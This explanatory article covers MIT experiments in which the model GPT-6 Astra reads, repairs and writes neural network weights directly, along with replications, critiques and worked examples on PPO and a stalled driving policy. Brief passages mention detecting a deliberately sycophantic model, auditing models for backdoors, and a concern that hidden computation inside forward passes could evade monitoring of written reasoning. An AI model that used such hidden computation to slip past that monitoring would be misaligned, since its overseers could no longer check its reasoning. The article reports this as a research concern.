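# GPT-6 Astra repairing faulty neural networks and writing working ones by setting their weights directly

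## The experiments and the background they need

In weight-space programming, a large language model builds or changes a neural network by working out what its weights should be and setting them directly. Weights are the internal numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs, and engineers normally let an automatic training procedure choose them. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), introduced the term in a research blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November 2026. In eight experiments, they asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI had released in September, to infer what a network did from its weights, repair networks that performed badly, or write new ones from scratch.

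Takehi and colleagues mainly claim that frontier language models handle weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Astra named the games that small networks had learned to play, and wrote game-playing networks that outscored ones trained for 100 million steps. It also changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, after which that model solved about six times as many problems on a maths test. The researchers barred Astra from writing a training loop in any of these experiments. From these results, they predict that language models will soon take over the optimisation of neural networks and will do it "natively", meaning that the language model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or ought to compute, and changes the weights accordingly. They contrast this with Adam and Muon, two widely used formulas that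 turn measured errors into weight changes regardless of what any weight is for.

The prediction goes well beyond what the experiments tested. The largest network in them had 0.8 billion weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated several of the experiments in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. They note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the post's most speculative proposals (auditing models for backdoors, recursive self-improvement) are untested. Some commentators call the post a paper, but the academic replications that followed in the same month cite it as a blog post. These include *Same Fix, Different Weights*, in which Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

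### Weights, units and a forward pass

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units. A unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with one further number of its own, the bias. (Counts of a network's "weights" usually include the biases, and they do here.) A ReLU unit, short for rectified linear unit, then passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero if it is not. For a unit with two inputs:

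output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

In a toy game, a paddle has to get under a falling ball. If x₁ is the ball's column, x₂ is the paddle's column, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0, the unit outputs the distance from the paddle to the ball when the ball is to the right, and zero otherwise. With the ball in column 7 and the paddle in column 4, the sum is 7 − 4 = 3, so the output is 3. With the ball in column 2, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2, so the output is 0. A second unit with the signs of the weights reversed outputs the distance when the ball is to the left.

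A further layer has two output units, "move right" and "move left". "Move right" takes its value from the first unit in the earlier layer and "move left" from the second, each with a weight of 1. The output with the higher score is the move. These weights were chosen without training, and they give a complete policy network, meaning a network that takes in the state of a game or simulation and scores each possible action.

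A forward pass is one run of a network from inputs to outputs. When the MIT experiments limit the number of forward passes, each pass can cover a batch of 128 Go games or hundreds of maths problems, so a limit of fifty passes can allow thousands of games.

The networks in the experiments work the same way but are larger. The one Astra wrote for Go on a 9×9 board has 243 inputs, six hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 512 ReLU units each, and 82 outputs. The first hidden layer has 243 × 512 weights and 512 biases, or 124,928 numbers, and the whole network has 1,480,274.

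### How training normally sets the weights

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes how engineers usually make neural networks. They choose the network's architecture, the data or reward, and the measure of error. A numerical optimiser then tunes every weight by gradient descent, so nobody picks the weights one by one. The network starts with small random weights. For each weight, the optimiser calculates how much a slight increase would change the error, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times.

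One step of gradient descent on the two-input unit above can be worked out by hand, without knowing what the inputs represent. Suppose the training data gave 2 as the right output for a ball in column 7 and a paddle in column 4, where the unit's output is 3. The squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1. Its slope is 2 × 1 × 7 = 14 for w₁, 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 for w₂, and 2 for the bias. With a step size of 0.005, gradient descent moves w₁ from 1 to 0.93, w₂ from −1 to −1.04 and b from 0 to −0.01. The output becomes 6.51 − 4.16 − 0.01 = 2.34, and the squared error drops to about 0.12.

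Each slope contains the input as a factor, so if an input is always zero, the slopes for its weights are also zero and training never changes them. Goworek and colleagues use this to explain why the first layer of a trained game network looks like a map of the board: the weights for cells where nothing ever appeared keep their small starting values.

Games add a difficulty, because they supply no right answer for each move, only rewards that may arrive many moves later. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a standard way round this and the source of most of the networks that Astra read, repaired or competed against. The policy network plays a batch of episodes (complete plays from start to finish), picking its moves at random according to the probabilities that its scores imply. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each position. The amount by which a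 move turned out better or worse than that estimate is the move's advantage, A. PPO then uses gradient descent to make moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how much the policy can gain from any one batch. Write r for the new probability of a move divided by its old probability. PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

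where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. If a good move had a probability of 0.25, raising it beyond 0.30 earns nothing more, so one lucky episode cannot throw the whole policy off course. After a few such updates PPO discards the batch and the network plays again. The networks that served as baselines for Astra's game players had gone through 100 million and 500 million steps of this, and the strongest Go opponent had trained on about 20 million games.

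Someone who sets weights without gradients doesn't have those slopes. They can recover one by nudging a weight, running the network and looking at the result, but doing this for every weight in the Go network would take about 1.5 million runs, and Astra had at most 50 batches. Some gradient-free methods, such as evolution strategies, nudge many weights at once, but as Kundu notes, they also need far more evaluations than this budget allows. The weights therefore have to come from a plan made by someone who knows what each unit is for, as with the ball and the paddle.

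Training with gradients does not always take much compute. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained at most 139,750 of Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights on the model's own correct answers. The training took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor. It raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments).

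### What Astra could see and do in each experiment

Takehi and colleagues tested Astra in two main conditions. In the no-tools condition, Astra received a prompt containing either the weights as text or a specification of the network to write, and it replied once. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) quotes the wording from the game-naming experiment: "You have no tools: no code execution, no calculator, nothing to run." In the Python condition, Astra worked in a code session where it could multiply, sort and search the weights. In some experiments it could also run the network a limited number of times.

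Experiment 2 used diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in steps. Experiment 3 used small language models that predict text one character at a time, and Astra had to find their copying heads, the components that repeat earlier text. The car in experiment 4 drives in Kinetix, a physics simulator, and the games in experiment 5 come from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari benchmark. In experiment 7, Astra had to tell which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with the user regardless of the facts.

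| No. | Task | Weights in the network | Weights as text? | Python? | Could Astra run the network? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the game a policy network plays | 17,253 | Yes | No | No | 4 of 4 games |
| 2 | Name the shape a diffusion model draws | 23,824 | Yes | No | No | 3 of 3 shapes |
| 3 | Name a text model's training language; find its copying heads | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts; heads exact in all 3 models |
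| 4 | Repair a car-driving policy | 171,664 | Yes | No | No, but it saw one recorded failure | From no successes to 100% |
| 5 | Write networks for three MinAtar games | About 20,000 | All start at zero | No | No | Beat 100-million-step PPO on all three, 500-million-step PPO on Breakout only |
| 6 | Write a 9×9 Go network | 1.48 million | No | Yes | 0 to 50 passes | With 0, beat two small PPO networks; with 50, also beat one of equal size |
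| 7 | Pick the sycophantic model of a pair | 270 million | No | Yes | At first no; later, attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 0 of 4 attempts; later 3 of 3 pairs |
| 8 | Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 0.8 billion | No | Yes | 10, 25 or 50 passes | MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% with 50 |
| 8, control | Do the same for Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | No | Yes | Up to 50 passes | No real gain |

The layout follows a table by Matthew Honnibal, author of the spaCy language-processing library, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026). Honnibal's entry for Go, "Beats PPO", overstates the result. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter essay that sorts the experiments by strength of evidence, reports that with no forward passes, Astra's network won only 26 to 43% of its games against the PPO network of equal size. Honnibal also lists only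 the 50-pass budget for Qwen, although the researchers tried three budgets. Experiments 3, 7 and 8 have a "No" under "Weights as text", but Astra still worked on the weights in them through code.

Only experiments 1, 2 and 4 gave Astra a trained network's raw numbers and no tools for computation, and the largest of those networks has about 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model, large or small, involved Python. Honnibal objects that the post therefore groups separate techniques under one name.

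### Where the faults came from

Both networks that Astra repaired had faults that the researchers had not planted. After PPO training, the car policy could not do its task, which requires backing up before jumping a ramp. It drove into the ramp and stalled, and Maier reports no successes in 256 episodes before the repair. The documentation for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a public model, includes a warning that it can get stuck in loops while reasoning. With the experiment's settings, 93% of its MATH-500 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

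This makes the repairs more interesting than removing a planted bug, since Astra had no intact original to restore. Astra did have help finding the problems, though. The car prompt included a recording of one failed episode. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Qwen prompt named looping as a possible issue, although the prompt gave no hint of how to stop it.

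The sycophantic model in experiment 7 is different because somebody created the trait on purpose. Kundu describes both models in each pair as finetunes of Gemma 3 270M, so the sycophancy came from further training, not from setting chosen weights by hand. For the replication, Kundu built three pairs, each with one honest and one sycophantic model, using 545 training steps that could alter about 100 million weights in each model. These settings are Kundu's, not MIT's.

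### The logs and the audit

Anyone can check much of this in the logs, which Takehi and colleagues put in a public repository. According to Maier, the repository contains all the prompts and replies, summaries of Astra's reasoning, its code and the code's output, the networks that Astra examined or produced, and the test results from which the reported scores come. An audit of all 1,125 model turns confirmed that Astra had no tools beyond those each experiment allowed. This matters most for the no-tools results, because a single hidden code call would change what the experiment measured.

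Outsiders have used the released prompts and logs to check the experiments. Willison compared the four prompts of experiment 1 and found them identical apart from the weights, so nothing else in the text could have revealed the answer. A Hugging Face engineer rebuilt the edited Qwen model from the logs and reran its evaluation. The records also show that a small edit took a lot of work. Franzen (2026) reports in the VentureBeat article *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the best Qwen attempt took 158 turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service outage.

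The release contains summaries of Astra's reasoning but not the reasoning itself, which OpenAI keeps hidden. Goworek and colleagues found that it also lacks the PPO networks used as baselines for the MinAtar games, so nobody can rerun those baselines. Kundu adds that most of the experiments rest on one to four attempts and that the post does not state how the researchers graded answers. Kundu's claim that the original had no controls is too harsh, because Goworek and colleagues describe a test with shuffled weights as part of the MIT work, and Maier counts the failed attempt to improve Gemma as a fair negative control.

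## Telling what a network does from its weights

Anyone who wants to repair a network without gradients first has to find out what its weights do. Takehi and colleagues tested this step alone in their first three experiments, in which Astra answered questions about a network without changing it.

### Naming the game

Experiment 1 used four policy networks that had learned to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway (a 1981 Atari game about crossing a busy road) on a 10×10 grid. Each network takes in the grid as five channels of 100 numbers, one per cell, which makes 500 inputs. The prompt labelled the channels as the agent (whatever the player controls), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each input has one weight for each of the 32 units in the first hidden layer, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights, or 93%, connect directly to a cell in a labelled channel.

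Astra received these numbers as text, with no tools, and named all four games. It was 99% confident about Breakout. In Maier's summary of the post's explanation for that answer, the large weights on the agent channel lie along the bottom row. Weights for cells where nothing ever appears stay small, so the agent must have spent its time on that row. Something that only slides along the bottom edge is probably a paddle, and the famous game with a paddle at the bottom is Breakout.

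The last step takes some knowledge of video games. The gun in Space Invaders also slides along the bottom, and only the ball and the rows of fixed targets at the top rule that game out. Maier sees the whole inference as a sign of how much the labelled layout reveals.

### A heatmap from three lines of Python

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, goes further and argues that a good human researcher could have named the games as well. Each input corresponds to a known cell and a known kind of object, so it is easy to calculate which parts of the board the first layer responds to. Goedecke's three lines of Python load the file, pick out the first-layer weights, and work out the norm of each input's 32 weights:

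n = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

The norm measures how large the weights are overall, ignoring their signs. It would be 0.28 if all 32 weights were about 0.05 in size, and 2.8 if they were about 0.5. The 500 norms make five 10×10 pictures, one per channel. In Goedecke's pictures, the Breakout agent appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, and the moving objects in Pac-Man trace out the maze. Goedecke thinks a reader could name at least three of the four games at a glance. A commenter on the forum Hacker News disagreed that the pictures were so obvious, which Goedecke attributed to unfamiliarity with the toy games researchers tend to use.

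The objection is right about where the answer is, but Astra could not run code. Calculating every norm exactly would take 16,000 squares, 500 sums and 500 square roots. Goedecke concedes that doing this without Python is superhuman mental arithmetic, though not superhuman AI research. But Astra may not have needed exact norms. It could find the paddle by noticing which lines of the prompt contain bigger numbers and working out which cells those lines belong to.

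### The same prompts on a laptop

A much smaller model seems to work in roughly the same way. Willison gave three of the four prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that takes up 17 GB on a laptop, and it got all three right. It named Pac-Man after 46 minutes and 43,506 reasoning tokens (72% confidence), Breakout after 52 minutes (88%) and Pong after 65 minutes (75%). A fourth run, on Freeway, was still going when Willison published. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, named Breakout in under ten minutes with 19,493 reasoning tokens, but Willison ran it on a hosted service.

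Qwen's reasoning can be read, unlike Astra's. In the sample that Willison quotes, Qwen looks for large weights on the agent channel and picks out input 435. The inputs are ordered cell by cell, with five channels per cell, and inputs, rows, columns and channels are all numbered from zero. Since 435 = (8 × 10 + 7) × 5 + 0, this input is the agent channel (channel 0) for the cell at row 8, column 7, near the bottom of the board.

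Goworek and colleagues ran the same test many more times, and Qwen did much worse than Willison's three runs suggest. As a control, they also gave models the weights shuffled within each matrix. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but changes their positions, so a model that still names the right game must be guessing.

| Model | Games named correctly | With shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | About chance |
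| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | About chance |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 of 12 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |

Qwen does get some information from the weights, since it was right 38% of the time with real weights and 15% with shuffled ones. But on Pong it gave its most common wrong answer slightly more often than the right one (10 times against 9). At the rates Goworek and colleagues measured, Qwen would be right on all three of Pac-Man, Breakout and Pong about one time in nineteen, so Willison was probably lucky.

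The shuffled networks also show why a model's stated confidence is, by itself, weak evidence that its answer is right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Models seem to have become reliable at identifying networks from their weights by July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which got 28 of 29 right.

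### A playing card as 45,000 numbers

Astra's answer for Pac-Man included a diagram of the maze, so Astra had turned a long list of numbers back into a two-dimensional picture. In *What Did Astra See?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Eam and Skye (2026) tested whether it could do the same with an ordinary image. They reduced a picture of the jack of spades from Wikipedia to 100×150 pixels and wrote the red, green and blue values of every pixel into a text file. The file contained 45,000 numbers, with nothing to mark where each row of pixels ended. They asked Astra what the file was and told it to use no tools except those it needed to read the file.

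Astra recognised image data, and its best guess was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It described a white background, black corner markings, and a coloured figure that repeats upside down in the lower half. It was more confident that the picture was a card than about the rank and suit.

Astra needed some idea of the row length to see the figure, because with the wrong length each row shifts sideways against the one above and the picture smears. Since 100 is an obvious width to try, Eam and Skye squeezed the card to 94 pixels wide and asked again. Astra still guessed the jack of spades.

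Eam and Skye find this worrying. One way to monitor a language model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and they suspect that Astra can do a lot of computation inside its forward passes, which leave no written record. One public drawing of one card is weak evidence for that, and without Astra's full reasoning, outsiders can't tell how much of the decoding it wrote out. Qwen, at least, wrote tens of thousands of tokens to read a 10×10 board. But a written record may not help much either, since Willison had Qwen's full reasoning and called it "almost incomprehensible".

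### Games and images that the model has not met

The norm of an input's weights shows where objects appear, but not how the network responds to them. The response depends on the signs of the weights and on the later layers, which turn the first layer's outputs into moves. In the four MIT games, a model can skip working out the response from the weights, because once it recognises a game such as Breakout, it already knows the rules.

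Goworek and colleagues therefore designed three new games, trained networks to play them, and gave Astra the weights. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. It often named a familiar game whose rules did not fit. This is a serious limit for repair, because a fault is more likely to lie in how a network responds to the board than in the board's layout.

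In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) also removed the labels. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5 as text, with no tools. The prompt named only the input channels (red, green and blue), not the outputs. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small patches of weights to every part of an image. Their first layer has no separate weights for each position, so a heatmap like Goedecke's would not reveal any layout.

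Ahmed had stopped training one network after only three updates, and Opus worked out that there had been about three. Opus used the running averages that the network keeps of its internal values. The software starts these averages at fixed numbers and moves them a set fraction of the way towards the data at each update, so the distance they have moved indicates how many updates there were.

Opus did badly at identifying what the networks' training images showed. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence, but it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on CIFAR-10's animal photographs.

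One of Ahmed's controls suggests that Opus got its correct answers by finding the grouping of classes in the weights and filling in the names from memory. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, in a well-known order. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without otherwise changing the network. Opus still found that these four outputs belonged together, which is a real feature of the weights. But it interpreted the outputs by the standard order, in which output 2 is "bird", although output 2 was now "airplane", and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

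Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed did not test Astra. But Goworek and colleagues saw a similar habit in Astra, which gave their new games familiar names.

### Shapes, languages and copying heads

Experiment 2 used three small diffusion models that draw a circle, a triangle or a square. Astra again had only the weights as text, and it named the right shape for all three. In repeat runs by Goworek and colleagues, Astra was right 9 times out of 9 and Opus 5.5 8 times out of 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had done very well on the games, recognised the circle in all three runs, the triangle in one and the square in none.

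Here the most revealing weights are at the output end of the network, where each unit in the last hidden layer has one weight for each pixel of the picture. Arranged as an image, those weights are the pattern that the unit adds to the drawing, so they already look something like the shape. Maier notes that Astra drew outlines, although the networks produce filled shapes. Astra had found the contour without working out the picture that the network would make.

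Experiment 3 used three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each had learned to predict text one character at a time in one of three languages. A transformer turns each character into a vector (a list of numbers), processes the vectors in further layers, and converts the result into a score for every possible next character. Takehi and colleagues removed the layers at both ends, which do the converting, so Astra could not look up which vector stood for which letter. It could analyse the remaining weights with Python but could not run the network.

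Astra named the right language in all six attempts, though its stated confidence was only between 0.48 and 0.62. A random guess among three languages would warrant a confidence of 0.33. Astra was either underconfident or somewhat lucky.

Astra also had to find each model's copying heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A copying head uses this to repeat earlier text. For example, if the name "Kowalski" has appeared once and the text has now reached "Kowa" again, a copying head that reads from the "l" in the first "Kowalski" raises the score for "l" as the next character.

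Finding such a head from weights alone is possible because two matrices determine what it passes on. If x is the vector at the earlier position, the head multiplies it by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O, and adds the result, OVx, at the current position. Roughly speaking, a head copies if OVx points the same way as x. If it turned (1, 3) into (2, 6), it would strengthen whatever it had found; if it turned (1, 3) into (−2, −6), it would suppress it. In general, one multiplies the two matrices together and looks for vectors that the product only stretches:

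OVx = λx

Many positive values of λ are a sign of copying. The calculation needs no text and no forward pass.

The heads that Astra picked out exactly matched the measured copying heads in all three models. Maier considers this the strongest part of the experiment because the researchers could check every answer against a measurement. Maier also points out that humans devised the technique. The interpretability researcher Nelson Elhage and colleagues had already published it, which weakens the post's suggestion that Astra reads weights better than people would. However, Takehi and colleagues never mentioned the method to Astra, so Astra had to think of it, write the code and interpret the results.

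Of the results on reading weights, this is also the closest to what a repair needs, because it identifies particular components and what they do. But in experiment 7, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

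## Repairing a driving policy that never reached its goal

In Experiment 4, Astra had to work out why a trained network failed at its task and then change the weights so that it succeeded. In Honnibal's table of what each experiment allowed, this was the only experiment in which Astra both read a trained network's raw numbers and changed them without writing any code.

### A level that needs a run-up

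Experiment 4 uses one level of Kinetix, a simulator of simple two-dimensional physics. *Kinetix* (2024) introduced the simulator as a way to train general agents on a wide range of physical control tasks. Usually in Kinetix, a green object has to touch a blue one without touching anything red. In this level, a car has to jump over a red strip to reach a blue box. A ramp leads up to the jump, but the car needs to back up first to get enough speed.

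A rough calculation shows why, with numbers invented for illustration. Suppose the engine accelerates the car at 3 m/s² on flat ground, and the ramp is 2 m long with a slope of 30°. On the ramp, gravity pulls the car back at 5 m/s², so even at full power it loses speed at 2 m/s². After a run-up of d metres, its speed v at the top of the ramp is given by

v² = 2 × 3 × d − 2 × 2 × 2 = 6d − 8

With a run-up of 1 m, the right-hand side is negative, so the car stalls on the ramp. With 5 m, v² is 22 and the car flies about 1.9 m. With 9 m, v² is 46 and it flies about 4 m. If the strip is 3.5 m wide, the car needs a run-up of just over 8 m.

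*GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that PPO trained the policy for about a billion steps, but the car still stalled on the ramp and failed in all 256 episodes.

### Why a billion steps did not help

PPO can only reinforce moves that the policy tries, and an untrained policy is very unlikely to try a long reversal by chance. Suppose that at every step the policy chooses with equal probability to drive forward, coast or reverse, and that a sufficient run-up takes 20 steps of reversing. The chance of reversing 20 times in a row is (1/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion, so it would happen about 0.3 times on average in a billion steps. The reversing steps don't have to be consecutive, but random moves mostly cancel out. After 100 of them, the car is typically only about eight steps' worth of driving from where it began. Even if the car does back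 up far enough, it must then drive forward for long enough to use the run-up.

Training can make these odds worse. Designers of such tasks often add a small reward for getting closer to the target, because an untrained policy that rarely reaches the target learns nothing from a reward given only there. Driving forward then earns a reward immediately, while reversing is penalized. This gives reversing a negative advantage, so PPO makes it less likely. PPO's clipping rule limits the cut in its probability to about a fifth per batch, but after ten such cuts, a probability of 33% falls to 3.6%, and the chance of 20 reversals in a row falls to 1 in 10²⁹.

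Removing the progress bonus would not be enough, because partly learning to reverse doesn't help. In the example above, a car with a run-up of 1 m stalls and earns nothing. With 5 m, it lands on the red strip, which normally ends a Kinetix episode in failure. It earns the reward only with a run-up of more than 8 m. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve the average result, but here the first changes toward a longer run-up make the result worse.

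More of the same training is therefore a poor remedy, even when simulation is fast. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes an open-source simulator for training self-driving agents that runs 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight graphics processors, or a billion steps in about a minute and a half. Kinetix simulates different physics and may be much slower, but even at that speed, repeating the same drive up the ramp would not give the car's policy the useful experience it lacked.

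### What Astra had to work with

Astra's prompt contained the weights, the recording of one failed episode, a description of the scene, and an explanation of the network's inputs and outputs. In the no-tools condition, Astra had to submit all its changes in one reply, without testing any of them first.

The diagnosis was probably easier than the repair. Anyone who reads a description of a car, a ramp and a gap, and then sees the car stall on the ramp, is likely to think it needs a run-up. The weights add little to that diagnosis, but they matter for the repair. To make the car reverse, the changes have to outweigh whatever in the network currently makes it drive forward, so Astra needed some idea of how large the existing scores were.

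The explanation of inputs and outputs helped with both halves. In experiment 1, Astra had to infer what the network was for, but here the prompt included this information. If one input is the car's position and another its speed, a repair can use those quantities directly, without interpreting the features that training produced.

Goedecke thinks a smart human researcher could do every task in the MIT post, but doesn't discuss the tasks individually. This is easy to believe of the car task if the researcher has Python and a simulator and can test each change and adjust. Making about 6,000 changes to a list of 171,664 numbers without a calculator or a trial run is much more unusual.

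### Adding a reversal to a finished network

凤凰网 describes the edit as a new control path that makes the car back up to gather momentum and then drive forward at full speed. Neither Maier nor Honnibal says which units produce this behavior. Subtracting the original weights in the public logs from the edited ones would show every weight that changed.

The main difficulty is that the car passes the same spot twice and needs opposite moves each time. It should keep reversing on the way back and keep driving forward on the way to the ramp. A network with no memory of earlier steps can't distinguish these phases by position alone, but it can use the car's velocity, which is negative in one phase and positive in the other.

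Take the car from the earlier calculation, starting 1 m from the ramp. Let x be its distance in metres ahead of a chosen switch point 4 m behind the start, and let v be its forward speed. Suppose the trained network always gives "forward" a score of 5 and "reverse" a score of 0. Two ReLU units are enough to change its behaviour:

reverse score = 0 + 50 × max(0, x) − 500 × max(0, v)

The first unit is active when the car is ahead of the switch point and pushes the policy strongly toward reversing. The second is active when the car is moving forward and cancels that push.

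| Moment | x (m) | v (m/s) | Reverse score | Forward score | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 200 | 5 | Reverse |
| Just past the switch point | −0.1 | −4.8 | 0 | 5 | Forward, which brakes the car |
| Furthest back | −3.8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Forward |
| Foot of the ramp | 5 | 7.3 | −3,400 | 5 | Forward |
| Stalled on the ramp | 6.5 | 0 | 325 | 5 | Reverse |

The switch point lies only about halfway back because the car needs as much distance to brake as it took to build up speed. The car stops almost 9 m from the ramp, then builds up enough speed to clear the strip. The last row of the table shows an extra benefit. If the car ever stalls on the ramp, the second unit switches off because the speed is zero, and the car goes back for another run.

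The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out complications that Astra's edit had to handle. A trained network has no spare units, so an editor has to take over existing ones, preferably ones that contribute little. In a layer that receives 256 numbers from the layer before, taking over one unit means resetting 256 weights and a bias, most of them to zero, so that the old inputs no longer interfere. The signal also has to pass through any later layers without other units distorting it.

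This may be why the edit is fairly large. Astra changed about 3.5% of the weights, or roughly 6,000 numbers, while the example needs only a handful. Repurposing 23 units of the size just described would change 5,911 numbers. So the edit could still be a simple mechanism, with many of the changes only removing old connections.

Because the repair had to be made in a single reply, even a small mistake could make it fail. Suppose the editor in the example confused the sign of v, so that the second unit responded to backward motion. The car would start to reverse, the unit would cancel the reversal almost at once, and the car would creep back to the switch point and stay there. A safety margin would not prevent this failure, though it can cover an error in the length of the run-up, because backing up a few metres too far only takes extra time if there is room behind the car.

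Astra's edit worked the first time. As Maier reports, the repaired policy succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

### A fix for particular states

The new path in the example overrides the old policy in certain states and leaves it alone elsewhere. If S is the set of states in which the new units win, the repaired policy can be written as

new policy(s) = reverse, if s is in S; old policy(s), otherwise

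With gradient descent, by contrast, a training step that improves the policy in one state usually also changes its scores in others, because many states share the same weights. A policy trained on a hundred different ramps may therefore learn in general how much run-up a gap of a given width requires. But training on a new task also often makes a network worse at an old one.

An override avoids this damage, and an engineer can predict where it will act. But it can do only what its author built into it. In the example, the switch point is a fixed number, so if the strip were 4.5 m wide instead of 3.5 m, the car would back up as far as before, jump just under 4 m and land on red. A better override would calculate the switch point from the strip's width, if the network receives that width as an input, but then the author has to know the formula.

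Tests on altered levels could show whether Astra's edit contains a fixed run-up or something more flexible, but Maier, Honnibal and 凤凰网 report none with a wider strip, a different ramp or a new starting position. They also do not say how the 1,024 episodes differed from one another. If every episode began from the same position, the result shows that the car performs one manoeuvre very reliably. Maier considers the measurement solid but points out that it covers "one task and one edit", which limits what we can infer from it about Astra's success rate at repairs in general.

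### What an engineer would otherwise do

An engineer can try to repair a stuck policy in several ordinary ways. All of them supply the missing idea of a run-up, or at least make it easier to discover, and they differ mainly in how much the engineer has to know beforehand.

**Reshaping the reward.** The engineer can reward the car for backing up, but if every metre of reversing earns a point and driving forward has no penalty, the car can collect points forever by going back and forth. A safer method is to choose a quantity Φ that measures how promising a state is, and to add the change in Φ to the reward at every step. Going back and forth then earns nothing, because each gain is followed by an equal loss. If the engineer also sets Φ to zero at the end of every episode, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the added rewards sum to the same total for every policy. They therefore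 can't change which policy is best, but they reward the right moves sooner.

For the car in the example, a suitable choice while it is on flat ground is

Φ = d + v² / (2 × 3)

where d is the distance to the ramp. At the start, Φ is 1. It rises to about 9 while the car accelerates backwards, and then stays there while the car brakes and drives back to the ramp, because the distance it gives up comes back as speed. PPO would thus get an immediate reward for the part of the manoeuvre that it otherwise never discovers. But only someone who already understands the solution could write this formula, and with that understanding they could also write the manoeuvre itself.

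**Adding exploration** requires less insight. Engineers commonly give the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The policy then stops reversing less quickly, but 20 reversals in a row are still unlikely. Holding every choice for 20 steps helps far more. The car in the example then needs to choose "reverse" once and "forward" about three times, and a random policy makes those four choices in that order 1 time in 81. Holding choices makes control coarser, but the engineer can shorten the holds once the car has learned to reach the goal.

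In a simulator, the engineer can also start some episodes with the car already far from the ramp. Driving straight ahead succeeds from there, so the critic learns to assign a high value to those positions. Reversing from the normal starting position then leads towards states with a high expected reward, so PPO can reinforce it. This seems the best fit for the car level because it addresses the cause of the failure and requires only a rough idea of the answer. It can't be used when the engineer can't choose where an episode starts, as with many real machines.

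**Training on demonstrations.** A person can drive the car over the strip a few times, and gradient descent can then train the policy to copy the moves. However, small errors accumulate. If the copy has a 1% chance of a harmful mistake at each of 80 steps, it completes the manoeuvre without one only 45% of the time. A mistake may also put it in a situation the demonstrations never covered.

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2020) reduces this problem by letting the policy drive while an expert watches and takes over only when necessary. The method learns from the expert's moves and also from the moments when the expert does nothing, which suggest that the situation is acceptable. On a real and simulated driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples, or about one minute of expert control. This approach should suit the car level,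 because the policy goes wrong at one identifiable point and an expert would only have to take over there, but it still requires someone who can drive the car.

The simplest repair is to add a rule in ordinary code and leave the network unchanged. If the car is ahead of the switch point and not yet moving forward fast enough, the code makes it reverse. Otherwise, the network decides. This needs no training, and anyone can read, test or delete the rule. For one car on one level, a more elaborate repair would be hard to justify.

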